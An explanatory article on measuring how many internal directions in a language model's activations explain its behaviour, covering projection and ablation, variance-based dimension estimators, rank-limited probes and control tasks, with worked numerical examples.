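# Measuring how many internal directions explain a language model's behaviour

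## What does it mean to say that a few directions explain what a model does?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by computing long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study these lists to work out how the model produces its text, and they often report that some behaviour depends on only a handful of the thousands of possible "directions" in them. For instance, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) found in *Logical subspace in LLMs* that two directions are enough to carry a simple kind of logical inference through a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, whose internal lists are 4,096 numbers long. However, Quemy (2026) found in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that general next-word prediction needs 70 to 90 percent of the available directions in each of six models.

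Both results can be true, because a single task may need very little of the space that all tasks share. But Quemy also found that two directions account for 90 percent of the variation in the last layer of GPT-2 small, yet hardly matter for prediction. A small number can therefore mean that few directions matter to what the model does, or only that most of the variation lies along a few directions.

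### Activations, directions and subspaces

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from a running activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds the update to that vector.

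An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, and the activation's value along it is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A direction can line up with a single entry, but it usually mixes many. All the linear combinations of a set of directions form a subspace, whose rank is the number of independent directions in the set.

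Projection keeps the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace and drops the rest. Take k perpendicular directions and make them the columns of a matrix U. For an activation h and an average activation μ, the projection is

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, takes the value along each of the k directions, rebuilds a full-length vector from those k values, and adds the average back. Ablation instead uses I − UUᵀ in place of UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, to delete the part inside the subspace and keep the rest. Some researchers leave out the average and set the deleted part to zero. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) does this for a single direction w with the formula h − (h·w)w. When the average is far from zero, zeroing the deleted part can push the activation to values that never occur in normal use.

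Researchers can find directions with principal component analysis, which uses only the model's activations and not its output. The first principal component is the direction along which a sample of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Researchers can also use labelled examples to train a linear probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The weights in that sum define a direction.

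The direction that a probe reads and the direction that someone adds to an activation to change behaviour are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as d numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why. Suppose we rewrite all activations in new coordinates by multiplying them by an invertible matrix A. An added vector v becomes Av, but the probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w) to give the same reading as before. Unless A is a pure rotation or reflection, the two transform differently, so directions that coincide in one set of coordinates can differ in another.

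### Why researchers expect few directions to matter

The expectation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made popular. On this view, a network represents each feature of its input (a property such as gender, or the presence of a famous person's name) as a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The main argument for this is that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a layer can read a feature with one dot product if the feature lies along one direction. A nonlinear representation would take extra layers to decode.

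Early support came from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to single words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", which suggests a shared gender direction. How well this holds depends a lot on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings reached 75 percent accuracy on analogy questions but fell below 30 percent on a larger benchmark. The survey also describes a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell white stones from black ones were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the researchers trained probes to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's, because the model stored the information linearly by player, not by colour.

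Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is probably wrong; *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rates a demanding form of it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version holds up, but very little follows from it. A single direction for sentiment in one model is no evidence of a single direction for truthfulness, or for sentiment in another model. Even so, Lee and colleagues document that much of the literature takes linearity as a working assumption and builds its tools on it.

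The activations as a whole can also be complex even if the hypothesis is true. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by giving them directions that were not quite perpendicular, which caused some interference between them. This is called superposition, and it allows each behaviour to depend on few directions while the behaviours together use the whole space.

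Some features need more than one direction. The days of the week are the standard example, because Sunday is next to Monday but a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts them at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in a circle. This takes two coordinates, which for day number α are the cosine and sine of 2πα/7.

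Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They need this condition because any two unrelated features also take up two dimensions. The circle of days does well on this test. Latitude and longitude would fail it if they were independent of each other.

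Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation at the day's token to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The weekday evidence comes from models that were only fair at the task (Mistral got 31 of 49 prompts right and Llama 29), though both did much better on the same task with months. The circle rules out assuming that every feature is a single direction, but it is compatible with linearity in the broader sense because a plane is still a linear subspace, as both Engels and colleagues and Yao and colleagues point out.

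### Four questions behind one number

Someone who reports that "k directions explain" a behaviour may have measured any of four things.

Researchers estimate how many directions the activations vary along from the activations alone, using principal components or one of several other estimators of dimension. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, about two directions cover 90 percent of the variance. Quemy removed the variation along those two directions, keeping the average in place, and the model's predictions barely got worse.

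The number of directions needed to decode a property depends on the property as well as the model. Quemy could read GPT-2's own uncertainty about the next word approximately from around six coordinates, but reproducing its full set of predictions took hundreds. A probe can also succeed without finding every direction that carries the property. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used two methods to find a subspace for gender in BERT, an older language model. Gender was as easy to decode from either subspace as from the full activation. Deleting the subspace found by LEACE, a method designed for erasure, removed almost all information about gender, whereas plenty remained after they deleted the one found by an ordinary linear classifier. BERT's activations evidently encode gender redundantly, since the classifier's subspace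 was enough to decode it but did not contain all the information about it.

One way to count the directions behind a behaviour is to delete directions until the behaviour stops. When a deletion makes the model fail, the property may be gone, or it may survive in directions the model doesn't use. Jiang deleted a probe's direction from a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets nest, and the model lost close to a third of its accuracy. A new probe, trained on the altered activations, still read the nesting depth as perfectly as before.

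One way to count the directions behind a behaviour is to find the smallest set that preserves it when everything else is deleted. Kean and Boix-Adsera found their two directions for logic in Qwen3-8B this way, using a search they call the minimal viable subspace method. They also tested whether those two directions were necessary by deleting only them, and accuracy on the logic task fell to about chance. The two tests need not agree. A subspace can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has a spare copy it can use instead. When a behaviour depends on several components together, each can be necessary though none is sufficient.

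### A worked example with three coordinates

Jiang illustrates the problem of spare copies with a two-entry activation in which both entries equal the same label. Adding a third entry extends the example to variance. Let the activation be h = (a, b, c), where each entry has mean zero and a is independent of b and c.

- a has variance 98 and no bearing on the task.
- b equals the label, which is +1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. The next layer reads b and nothing else, and answers with its sign.
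- c equals b plus a little noise with standard deviation 0.1, so its variance is 1.01. Nothing reads it.

The total variance is 100.01, and the top principal component, the a axis, accounts for 98 percent of it. The table shows the effect of deleting different entries by setting them to zero, their average. A "fresh probe" is a probe trained on what remains after the deletion.

| Entries that remain | Variance kept | Accuracy of the next layer | Accuracy of a fresh probe |
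|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| b, c | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| a, c | 99% | 50% | about 100% |
| a, b | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| b | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Deleting b stops the behaviour, because the next layer then receives zero whatever the label is. A probe can still read the label from c, because the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to flip c's sign. Deleting c changes neither the behaviour nor what a probe can recover. Keeping only b preserves the behaviour with 1 percent of the variance, whereas keeping only the top principal component preserves nearly all the variance but none of the behaviour.

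In this table, stopping the behaviour takes one deletion, and hiding the label from a probe takes two, b and c. But the second count assumes that we delete whole entries. If we instead delete the single direction halfway between the b and c axes, (0, 1, 1)/√2, we are left with (a, −e/2, e/2), where e is the noise in c. The label cancels out of both entries, so this one deletion stops the behaviour and also hides the label. The number of deletions needed therefore depends on how we choose them, and a better choice may need fewer.

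In this example, the answer to all four questions is "one" if the best direction is chosen for each. One direction holds most of the variance, one is enough to decode the label, removing one stops the behaviour, and keeping one preserves it. These need not be the same direction, so two studies could report the same count and have no direction in common. Most of the variance is along a, which is useless for the other three purposes. An observer can decode the label from either b or c, but keeping a single direction preserves the behaviour only if that direction has some component along b.

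### What the number is for

Which count is useful depends on what someone plans to do with it. Monitoring a model requires directions from which a property can be decoded, preferably few, because a small monitor takes little compute and is easy to check. In the example, a monitor on c works perfectly until something interferes with b. After that, it keeps reporting a label that no longer affects the output. A monitor should preferably read directions that the model uses, and decoding accuracy can't establish whether the model uses them.

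Judging whether an edit is complete requires both a removal count and a fresh probe. Suppose a developer wants to remove a bias or a dangerous skill from a model. Deleting b would pass any test of behaviour, but the information would still be in c, where later training could lead another layer to use it. Jiang's check requires only one extra probe, but because that probe is linear, it would miss a copy stored in a more complicated format. The check also needs fresh data, because Naowarat and colleagues found that even LEACE, which guarantees complete linear erasure on the data used to fit it, left information behind in speech recordings outside that data.

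A mismatch between counts matters most when comparing models. The participation ratio, a common measure of spread, estimates roughly how many directions share the variance. For the final layer, Quemy obtained 1.17 in GPT-2 medium and 113 in Pythia-70m, a gap of nearly a hundredfold. But the two models needed fairly similar shares of their directions to keep prediction nearly intact, 75 percent and 88 percent respectively. Even scores from the same measure may not be comparable across models. Naowarat and colleagues caution that their own scores don't compare directly, because each score depends on how well the property can be decoded from that model's full activation.

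## How many dimensions do the activations themselves use?

Researchers can measure how many dimensions a set of activations takes up without labels, probes or any change to the model. They run the model on many prompts, record an activation from each (often the one at the last token), and describe how these points spread out. With enough prompts, points in a 4,096-dimensional space usually vary at least slightly along every direction, so a strict count would return 4,096. Every useful estimator therefore discounts directions with little variation, and estimators disagree because they do this differently.

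### One spectrum, several counts

Most estimators start from the spectrum, which is the list of variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the principal components. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all the recorded activations. Component i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total variance, and the shares add up to 1.

The simplest measure is the number of components it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90 percent. This count depends on the threshold, and nothing in the data favours 90 percent over 99. (Parallel analysis avoids a fixed threshold by keeping only the components whose variance exceeds what shuffled data would produce.)

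The stable rank is the total variance divided by the top component's variance, Σλᵢ/λ₁, or 1/p₁. It depends only on the top component's share of the variance, p₁, so it stays the same however the remaining variance is distributed.

The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², or 1/Σpᵢ². Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain its appeal with a simple case in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. If D components have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is D. One more component with a tiny variance would raise the strict rank to D + 1 but barely change the participation ratio.

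The entropy-based effective rank, exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), treats the variance shares pᵢ as probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread. Like the participation ratio, it equals D when D components share the variance equally, but it gives small components more weight.

Suppose the variances are 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. They add up to 100, so each variance is also its percentage of the total. The last column of the table shows the results after adding an eighth coordinate with a variance of 9,900.

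| Measure | Formula | Seven variances | With the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rank | number of variances above zero | 7 | 8 |
| Components for 99% | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.99 | 7 | 1 |
| Components for 90% | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Entropy-based rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 4.5 | 1.07 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 3.2 | 1.02 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2 | 1.01 |

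The same seven numbers can have an "effective dimension" from 2 to 7, depending on the measure. The stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, and the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based rank, because all three belong to one family of formulas, (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). This formula gives the stable rank as α goes to infinity, the participation ratio at α = 2, and the entropy-based rank as α approaches 1. A larger α gives more weight to the biggest shares, pᵢ.

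The effective rank of these data is 4.5 if the entropy formula uses variances and 6.3 if it uses standard deviations. Both versions are called "effective rank", so two studies may report different values only because they used different formulas.

### A single coordinate can swamp the rest

Adding the eighth coordinate doesn't change the original seven, and the model can still use them as before, but the participation ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.02. A threshold of 99.9 percent would return six components (the new one and five of the old), but a researcher would have to know about the problem to choose that threshold.

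Qwen3-8B has a coordinate like this. Kean and Boix-Adsera report that from layer 6 onward, entry 2276 of the residual stream carries 99.98 percent of the variance around their reference average. The participation ratio therefore cannot exceed 1.0004, however the other 4,095 entries vary. The ratio of the top component's variance to the second's rises abruptly, from about 22 at layer 2 to about 85,000 at layer 6.

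Much of this variance probably has little to do with what the prompts are about. Entry 2276 and a second oversized entry take their large values mostly at attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of the model's attention almost regardless of their content. The first token of a text, the usual example, makes up 1.2 percent of the positions here but accounts for 56 percent of the two entries' summed squares. Leaving out the first token would not fix the count, because even if entry 2276 lost 56 percent of its variance and nothing else changed, it would still hold more than 99.9 percent of the total.

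Gemma-4-12B has no comparable coordinate. At every layer, its top component has at most 3.6 times the variance of the second. Kean and Boix-Adsera could preserve logical inference with two directions in a middle layer of Qwen and one in a middle layer of Gemma. These numbers hardly differ, although participation ratios would make Qwen look almost one-dimensional next to Gemma. In Qwen's later layers, the directions that preserved logical inference overlapped with the two oversized entries no more than expected by chance.

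GPT-2 medium looks like a milder case. Quemy found a participation ratio of 1.17 in its last layer, which means that one component holds about 92 percent of the variance. Researchers can reasonably drop such a component before measuring, but they should report doing so, because dropping it can change the result more than any real difference between models.

### Counting from nearest neighbours

All these measures count flat dimensions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two flat dimensions even though one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. A curve that twists through space could take up hundreds. The nonlinear intrinsic dimension allows for curvature by counting only the coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud of activations.

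The most common way to estimate how many dimensions the activations use is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) describes its four steps.

1. For each activation, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio q = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.
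3. Assume that the points are evenly spread around each activation, at least as far as its second neighbour. If the cloud has m dimensions, the fraction of ratios below any value q should then be 1 − q^(−m).
4. Choose the m that makes the observed ratios most likely. This works out as the number of activations divided by the sum of ln q over all of them.

The method works because the volume of a ball grows faster with its radius in higher dimensions. When there are many dimensions, a slightly larger radius adds a lot of volume, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first. By the formula in step 3, the median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

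One huge coordinate doesn't automatically push TwoNN's estimate to 1. But TwoNN relies on the smallest distances in the data, which noise distorts most. Noise moves each point slightly in every direction, so a thin sheet of points looks thick from close up. When Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on simulated data with a known local dimension and moderate noise, its estimate was much higher than the true value.

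In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) compared four nonlinear estimators of dimension on activations from Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa models. Estimates from every pair had a correlation above 0.45, but TwoNN agreed least with the others. For their main results, they preferred an estimator based on persistent homology, which tracks how points join into larger clusters as the allowed distance between them grows.

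### Too few prompts

The number of prompts limits how many dimensions any linear method can find. If we subtract the average of n activations from each of them, the results add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others. They can therefore span at most n − 1 dimensions. Fifty prompts with one activation each can't show more than 49 dimensions, even if the model's activations have thousands.

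The participation ratio goes wrong well before it reaches that ceiling. To see why, it helps to write the ratio in another way. Measure every activation from the average and take two independent ones, h and h′. The participation ratio then equals

(average of |h|²)² / average of (h · h′)²

In a cloud with many dimensions, two unrelated activations are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is small and the ratio is large. The usual calculation averages over all pairs in the sample, including each activation paired with itself. These self-pairs are only 1 in n of the total, but their dot product is the full squared length, which makes the bottom of the fraction too big. If the activations have similar lengths, the result is approximately

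1/estimate ≈ 1/true value + 1/n

If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 33 with 50 prompts and about 91 with 1,000. The bias also makes models look more alike than they are. If another model's true value is 1,000, its estimate with 50 prompts would be about 48, less than 1.5 times the first model's.

Chun and colleagues derive this law with an extra term, 1/Q, for experiments that record only Q of many neurons. The term matters for brain recordings, but much less for language models, where researchers can record every coordinate. The requirement of similar lengths is a bigger problem, since a sample from Qwen3-8B that mixes first tokens with ordinary ones would badly violate it.

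Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out the self-pairs, along with similar overlaps that come from subtracting the sample's own average. The correction needs at least four activations, and a small bias remains because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased ratio. On simulated data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tried it on a Llama 3 model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, whereas the corrected one hardly depended on the sample size.

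In the Llama test, the uncorrected estimates still had the right overall shape across layers, rising towards the middle of the model and then falling. Uncorrected estimates are therefore fairly safe for comparing layers with the same prompts, but not for comparing two papers that used different numbers of prompts.

Noise can instead push the estimate up. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this for a participation ratio calculated from token averages, where each average is the mean of one token's activations over a number of contexts. Because the number of contexts is limited, each average is slightly off, and the errors spread about equally over all the dimensions. This adds about the same amount to the variance in every dimension, which pulls the participation ratio towards the full width of the model.

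The size of the error depends on how much a token's activation changes with context, which varied by a factor of seven hundred across the seeds in the study. Activations tend to vary more with context in better models, so these models need a larger correction. Without it, the extra noise could look like extra dimensions. The correction is to split the contexts into two halves and calculate the ratio from the covariance between them, because errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other.

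### The choice of prompts

More prompts don't help if they are all alike, because a property that never changes across the prompts adds no variance, however much the model relies on it elsewhere. For example, if every sentence is in the past tense, the directions for tense will hardly show up in the spectrum.

Pedashenko and colleagues found that the measured dimension varies with genre. They treated each text as a cloud of points, one for each token, and estimated the cloud's nonlinear dimension. It was about 8 for scientific texts, about 9 for encyclopedic ones, and up to about 10.5 for opinion pieces and fiction. The order of the genres was nearly the same in all three models. Replacing abstracts with short stories could therefore raise the measured dimension by around 30 percent without any change to the model. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 150 tokens because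 their results were too unstable.

The same study found signs of a wide gap between the linear and nonlinear estimates of dimension. The nonlinear dimension was around 10, but it correlated best with the share of variance in the first 60 or so principal components. Pedashenko and colleagues take this as a hint that the clouds occupy about 60 linear dimensions and curve strongly within them, though this is fairly indirect evidence for the figure of 60.

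### Linear and nonlinear dimension can move in opposite directions

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that the two kinds of dimension don't always rise and fall together, which makes the gap between them matter more. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with twelve slots, each filled from a list of 50 words. If every slot varies independently, the sentences have twelve degrees of freedom. The researchers then tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which cut the degrees of freedom to as few as three but kept the frequency of each word the same. They also made a copy of each dataset with the words shuffled into a random order, so that the text no longer meant anything.

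They ran these sentences through Pythia models of seven sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. The TwoNN dimension was on the order of ten regardless of the model's width. The linear dimension, which is the number of principal components needed for 99 percent of the variance, was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to the width. Both were higher for sentences with more degrees of freedom. But shuffling the words made the TwoNN dimension collapse and the linear dimension rise.

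Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues measured surface complexity by compressing each dataset with gzip, a standard program that exploits repeated strings, regardless of their meaning. The compressed size had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the linear dimension in seven of the nine models, all except Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. It had no significant correlation with the TwoNN dimension in any of the nine. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the input and nonlinear dimension reflects its meaning.

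I think the first half of this conclusion is on firmer ground than the second.

Shuffling text destroys its meaning, but it also makes the text unlike almost anything in the training data. A model may process such text more crudely simply because it is unfamiliar, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lost meaning from the effect of unfamiliarity.

The study also tried the participation ratio and set it aside because it came out lower than the TwoNN estimate. The ratio can be lower because it isn't the dimension of a flat subspace containing the data, which can't have fewer dimensions than a curved surface inside it. In the worked example, eight coordinates can all vary independently and still have a participation ratio of 1.02.

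### High variance does not mean heavy use

Even a perfect estimate of dimension would only describe how the activations vary. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether features that matter equally to a network's output also account for equal variance in its activations. They trained small networks to compute several features of the same input, each with its own output. In the simplest experiment, the input was 32 binary digits. One output had to copy a single digit, and the other indicate whether the sum of four other digits was odd.

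The networks learned both tasks perfectly, as measured on held-out inputs. In the layer just before the outputs, both features played the same role, each determining one yes-or-no answer. Yet a follow-up article, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in that layer and the hard feature around 5 percent. A plot of the top two principal components shows two clusters, which differ only in the easy feature. Anyone who kept just those components would conclude that the network only copied a digit.

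The low-variance feature still affected the model's answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann took the difference between the activation patterns with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip either answer this way without affecting the other, except when the changes were extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change than flipping the easy one.

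Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the hard feature first. Another part arises because networks can compute a complicated feature in many ways, which spreads its variance over more patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four digits, the gap disappeared. Rarity also reduced a feature's share of the variance. A feature present in 10 percent of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

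The direction of the bias varies, which makes it hard to correct for. Shape accounted for the most variance in some image networks with residual connections, even though it was the hardest feature to learn, and certain training settings produced a slight bias towards hard features in the simple networks. These networks were also small and trained on artificial tasks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about large language models.

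There is more direct evidence from language models, however. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, kept only the top ten principal components and tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 84 to 23 percent and OLMo-2-7B's from 97 to 16 percent, both below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing the top components instead made very little difference. This fits Quemy's finding that GPT-2 small predicts almost as well without its two highest-variance directions.

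### Why measure variance at all?

A big practical advantage of variance measures is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a property, and a removal test needs a behaviour to disrupt. A spectrum only needs text, so researchers can calculate it for every checkpoint of a training run and see when something changes.

Li and colleagues tracked the entropy-based rank of last-token activations on 15,000 text sequences during the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The training loss fell fairly steadily, while the rank dropped early on, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. As the rank grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mostly when the rank later shrank.

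Training after the main run also changed the rank, which rose when developers fine-tuned a model on example answers or human preferences and fell when they used reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. One would expect this if the model had become more reliable but less varied, and the fall in rank fits that interpretation.

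Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the growth and contraction. They reproduced both in a simple linear model in which some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. If either condition was missing, the rank grew and then levelled off. Real language models meet both conditions. In the Pythia models that Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues followed, TwoNN, a measure of nonlinear dimension, dropped sharply as training approached step 1,000, about when scores on language tasks began to climb.

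This is decent evidence that dimension tracks something real about training. But Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and many things change at once while a model trains. Accuracy on SciQ improved while the rank grew and kept improving while it shrank, so a developer can't tell from a rise or fall in rank alone whether the model got better. They can use these changes to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely, but they need labels to find out what changed.

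## How many directions does a probe need to read a property?

A probe is trained on labels for one property, so researchers can use it to count the directions for that property. They restrict the probe to k directions in each activation, then find how small k can get before accuracy drops.

### Limiting a probe's rank

A linear probe for a property with K possible values multiplies the activation h by a matrix A, which has one row of d weights for each value. This gives each value a score, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) limits the rank of A by writing it as a product LR, where R has only k rows. The probe first computes Rh, a list of k numbers, and then computes all K scores using only those numbers.

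Getting a count from such probes takes four steps.

1. Split the labelled activations into a training set and a held-out set.
2. For each k, train L and R together from scratch.
3. Plot held-out accuracy against k, along with the accuracy of a probe whose rank has no limit.
4. Report the smallest k whose accuracy is within a stated margin of the unlimited probe's.

Training one full probe and cutting it down to its k strongest directions, to save time in step 2, overestimates how many directions the task needs. This is because training a full probe doesn't push it to concentrate on a few directions. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) shows the effect in linear maps that turn GPT-2 small's intermediate activations into next-token predictions. A map trained at rank 64 had an error within 7 percent of the full map's, but cutting the full map down to rank 64 raised the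 error by 54 percent.

The number of classes also limits how many directions a linear probe can use. A probe for K classes has a weight matrix with K rows, so its rank is at most K, and K − 1 directions are always enough because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest. A yes-or-no property therefore needs only one direction. This means a linear probe for truthfulness will always yield a single direction, whether or not the model represents truth along one.

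A probe may need far fewer directions than the ceiling. For the seven days of the week the ceiling is six, but two directions are enough if the days lie on a circle. If each day's row of weights points towards that day's place on the circle, the correct day always gets the highest score. The count can exceed the ceiling only if the property has more structure than a list of values or the classifier after the bottleneck is nonlinear.

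### Parse trees and parts of speech

The method comes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019). In a dependency parse tree, each word links to the word it depends on grammatically, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix B with k rows so that the squared length |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² would match this distance for any two words in a sentence, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' activations.

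They used these distances to recover 82.5 percent of the links from one layer of the larger BERT model. The best baseline, an untrained network on top of word embeddings, recovered 59.8 percent. They found that raising k beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gains in models with 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

Hewitt and Manning found it curious that all three models they compared needed about the same rank. Part of the reason may be the structure of parse trees. Matching every distance exactly in the tree of an n-word sentence takes n − 1 dimensions, because each link needs its own perpendicular direction. A 30-word sentence would therefore need 29 dimensions in any model. The number of directions a probe needs may depend as much on the property as on the model.

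Later studies sometimes fix k in advance rather than measure it. *H-Probes* (2026), for example, trains distance probes on Qwen models with a default of five dimensions.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, defined a property's dimension as the smallest k for which some probe restricted to k dimensions comes within a tolerance of the best probe on the full activation. They set the tolerance at five percentage points of held-out accuracy. For every k from 1 to 32, and then for 64, 128 and so on, they trained a projection to k dimensions together with a small neural network that classified the projected activation.

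They tried this on several layers of BERT and of ELMo, an older recurrent model. The tasks were to name a word's part of speech, name the grammatical relation between two linked words, and find the word that a given word depends on. For comparison, they repeated each sweep with "control" labels, which follow an arbitrary rule. The table gives the range of dimensions across these layers.

| Task | Real labels | Control labels |
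|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 4–10 | 26–256 |
| Type of grammatical relation (45 types) | 3–6 | 24–512 |
| Which word depends on which | 11–21 | 7–23 |

In the first two rows, the control labels need more directions than the property does, so the low counts can't be due only to the activations varying along few directions. The control fails in the third row, probably because its rule has only three possible outcomes and is too easy to learn.

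A probe may need few dimensions even at a layer that represents the property poorly. Hernandez and Andreas counted the dimensions a probe needed to come within a tolerance of each layer's own best accuracy. For parts of speech, BERT's word embeddings needed four dimensions to reach 81 percent, while its eighth layer needed seven to reach 88 percent. Some control tasks in an untrained BERT needed only one dimension, but even the best probe was right only about one time in ten.

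The count also refers to directions, not neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas dropped neurons one by one, they had to keep more than half of them to preserve accuracy.

### Perfect accuracy on random labels

High accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the activations encode a property. A yes-or-no probe on d-dimensional activations has d weights and a bias, so it has d + 1 unknowns. If d + 1 activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on in higher dimensions), requiring a score of +1 for each "yes" and −1 for each "no" gives d + 1 linear equations that have a solution whatever the labels. A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can therefore fit 2,000 examples perfectly even if their labels were decided by coin flips.

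Adding examples only slowly reduces a linear probe's ability to separate randomly labelled data. In d dimensions, a probe can still separate 2(d + 1) randomly labelled examples half of the time. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,194 examples.

Limiting the rank doesn't prevent this. The solution to those equations is a single direction, so a sweep judged by training accuracy would return k = 1 even for pure noise. A small k limits how many numbers reach the classifier, but each direction can still lie anywhere in the full d-dimensional space.

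Researchers often have fewer examples than dimensions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked whether a model's activations just before it answers a question can predict whether it will refuse or give a wrong answer. This comparison had 549 examples, while Qwen3-1.7B's activations have 2,048 dimensions. Kazei reduced the activations to 16 principal components, far too few for a probe to fit 549 arbitrary labels, and measured accuracy on examples that were not used to compute the components or train the probe.

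Held-out testing catches this kind of overfitting, because a probe trained on coin flips will get only about half of new coin flips right. It doesn't catch memorised facts that also help on the held-out set. For example, a part-of-speech probe could memorise that "table" is usually a noun. This would work on new sentences even if the model represented which word it was reading but nothing about grammar.

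### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this kind of memorising. They gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The words keep their tags in the held-out sentences, so a probe that has memorised them will score well there. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

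The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

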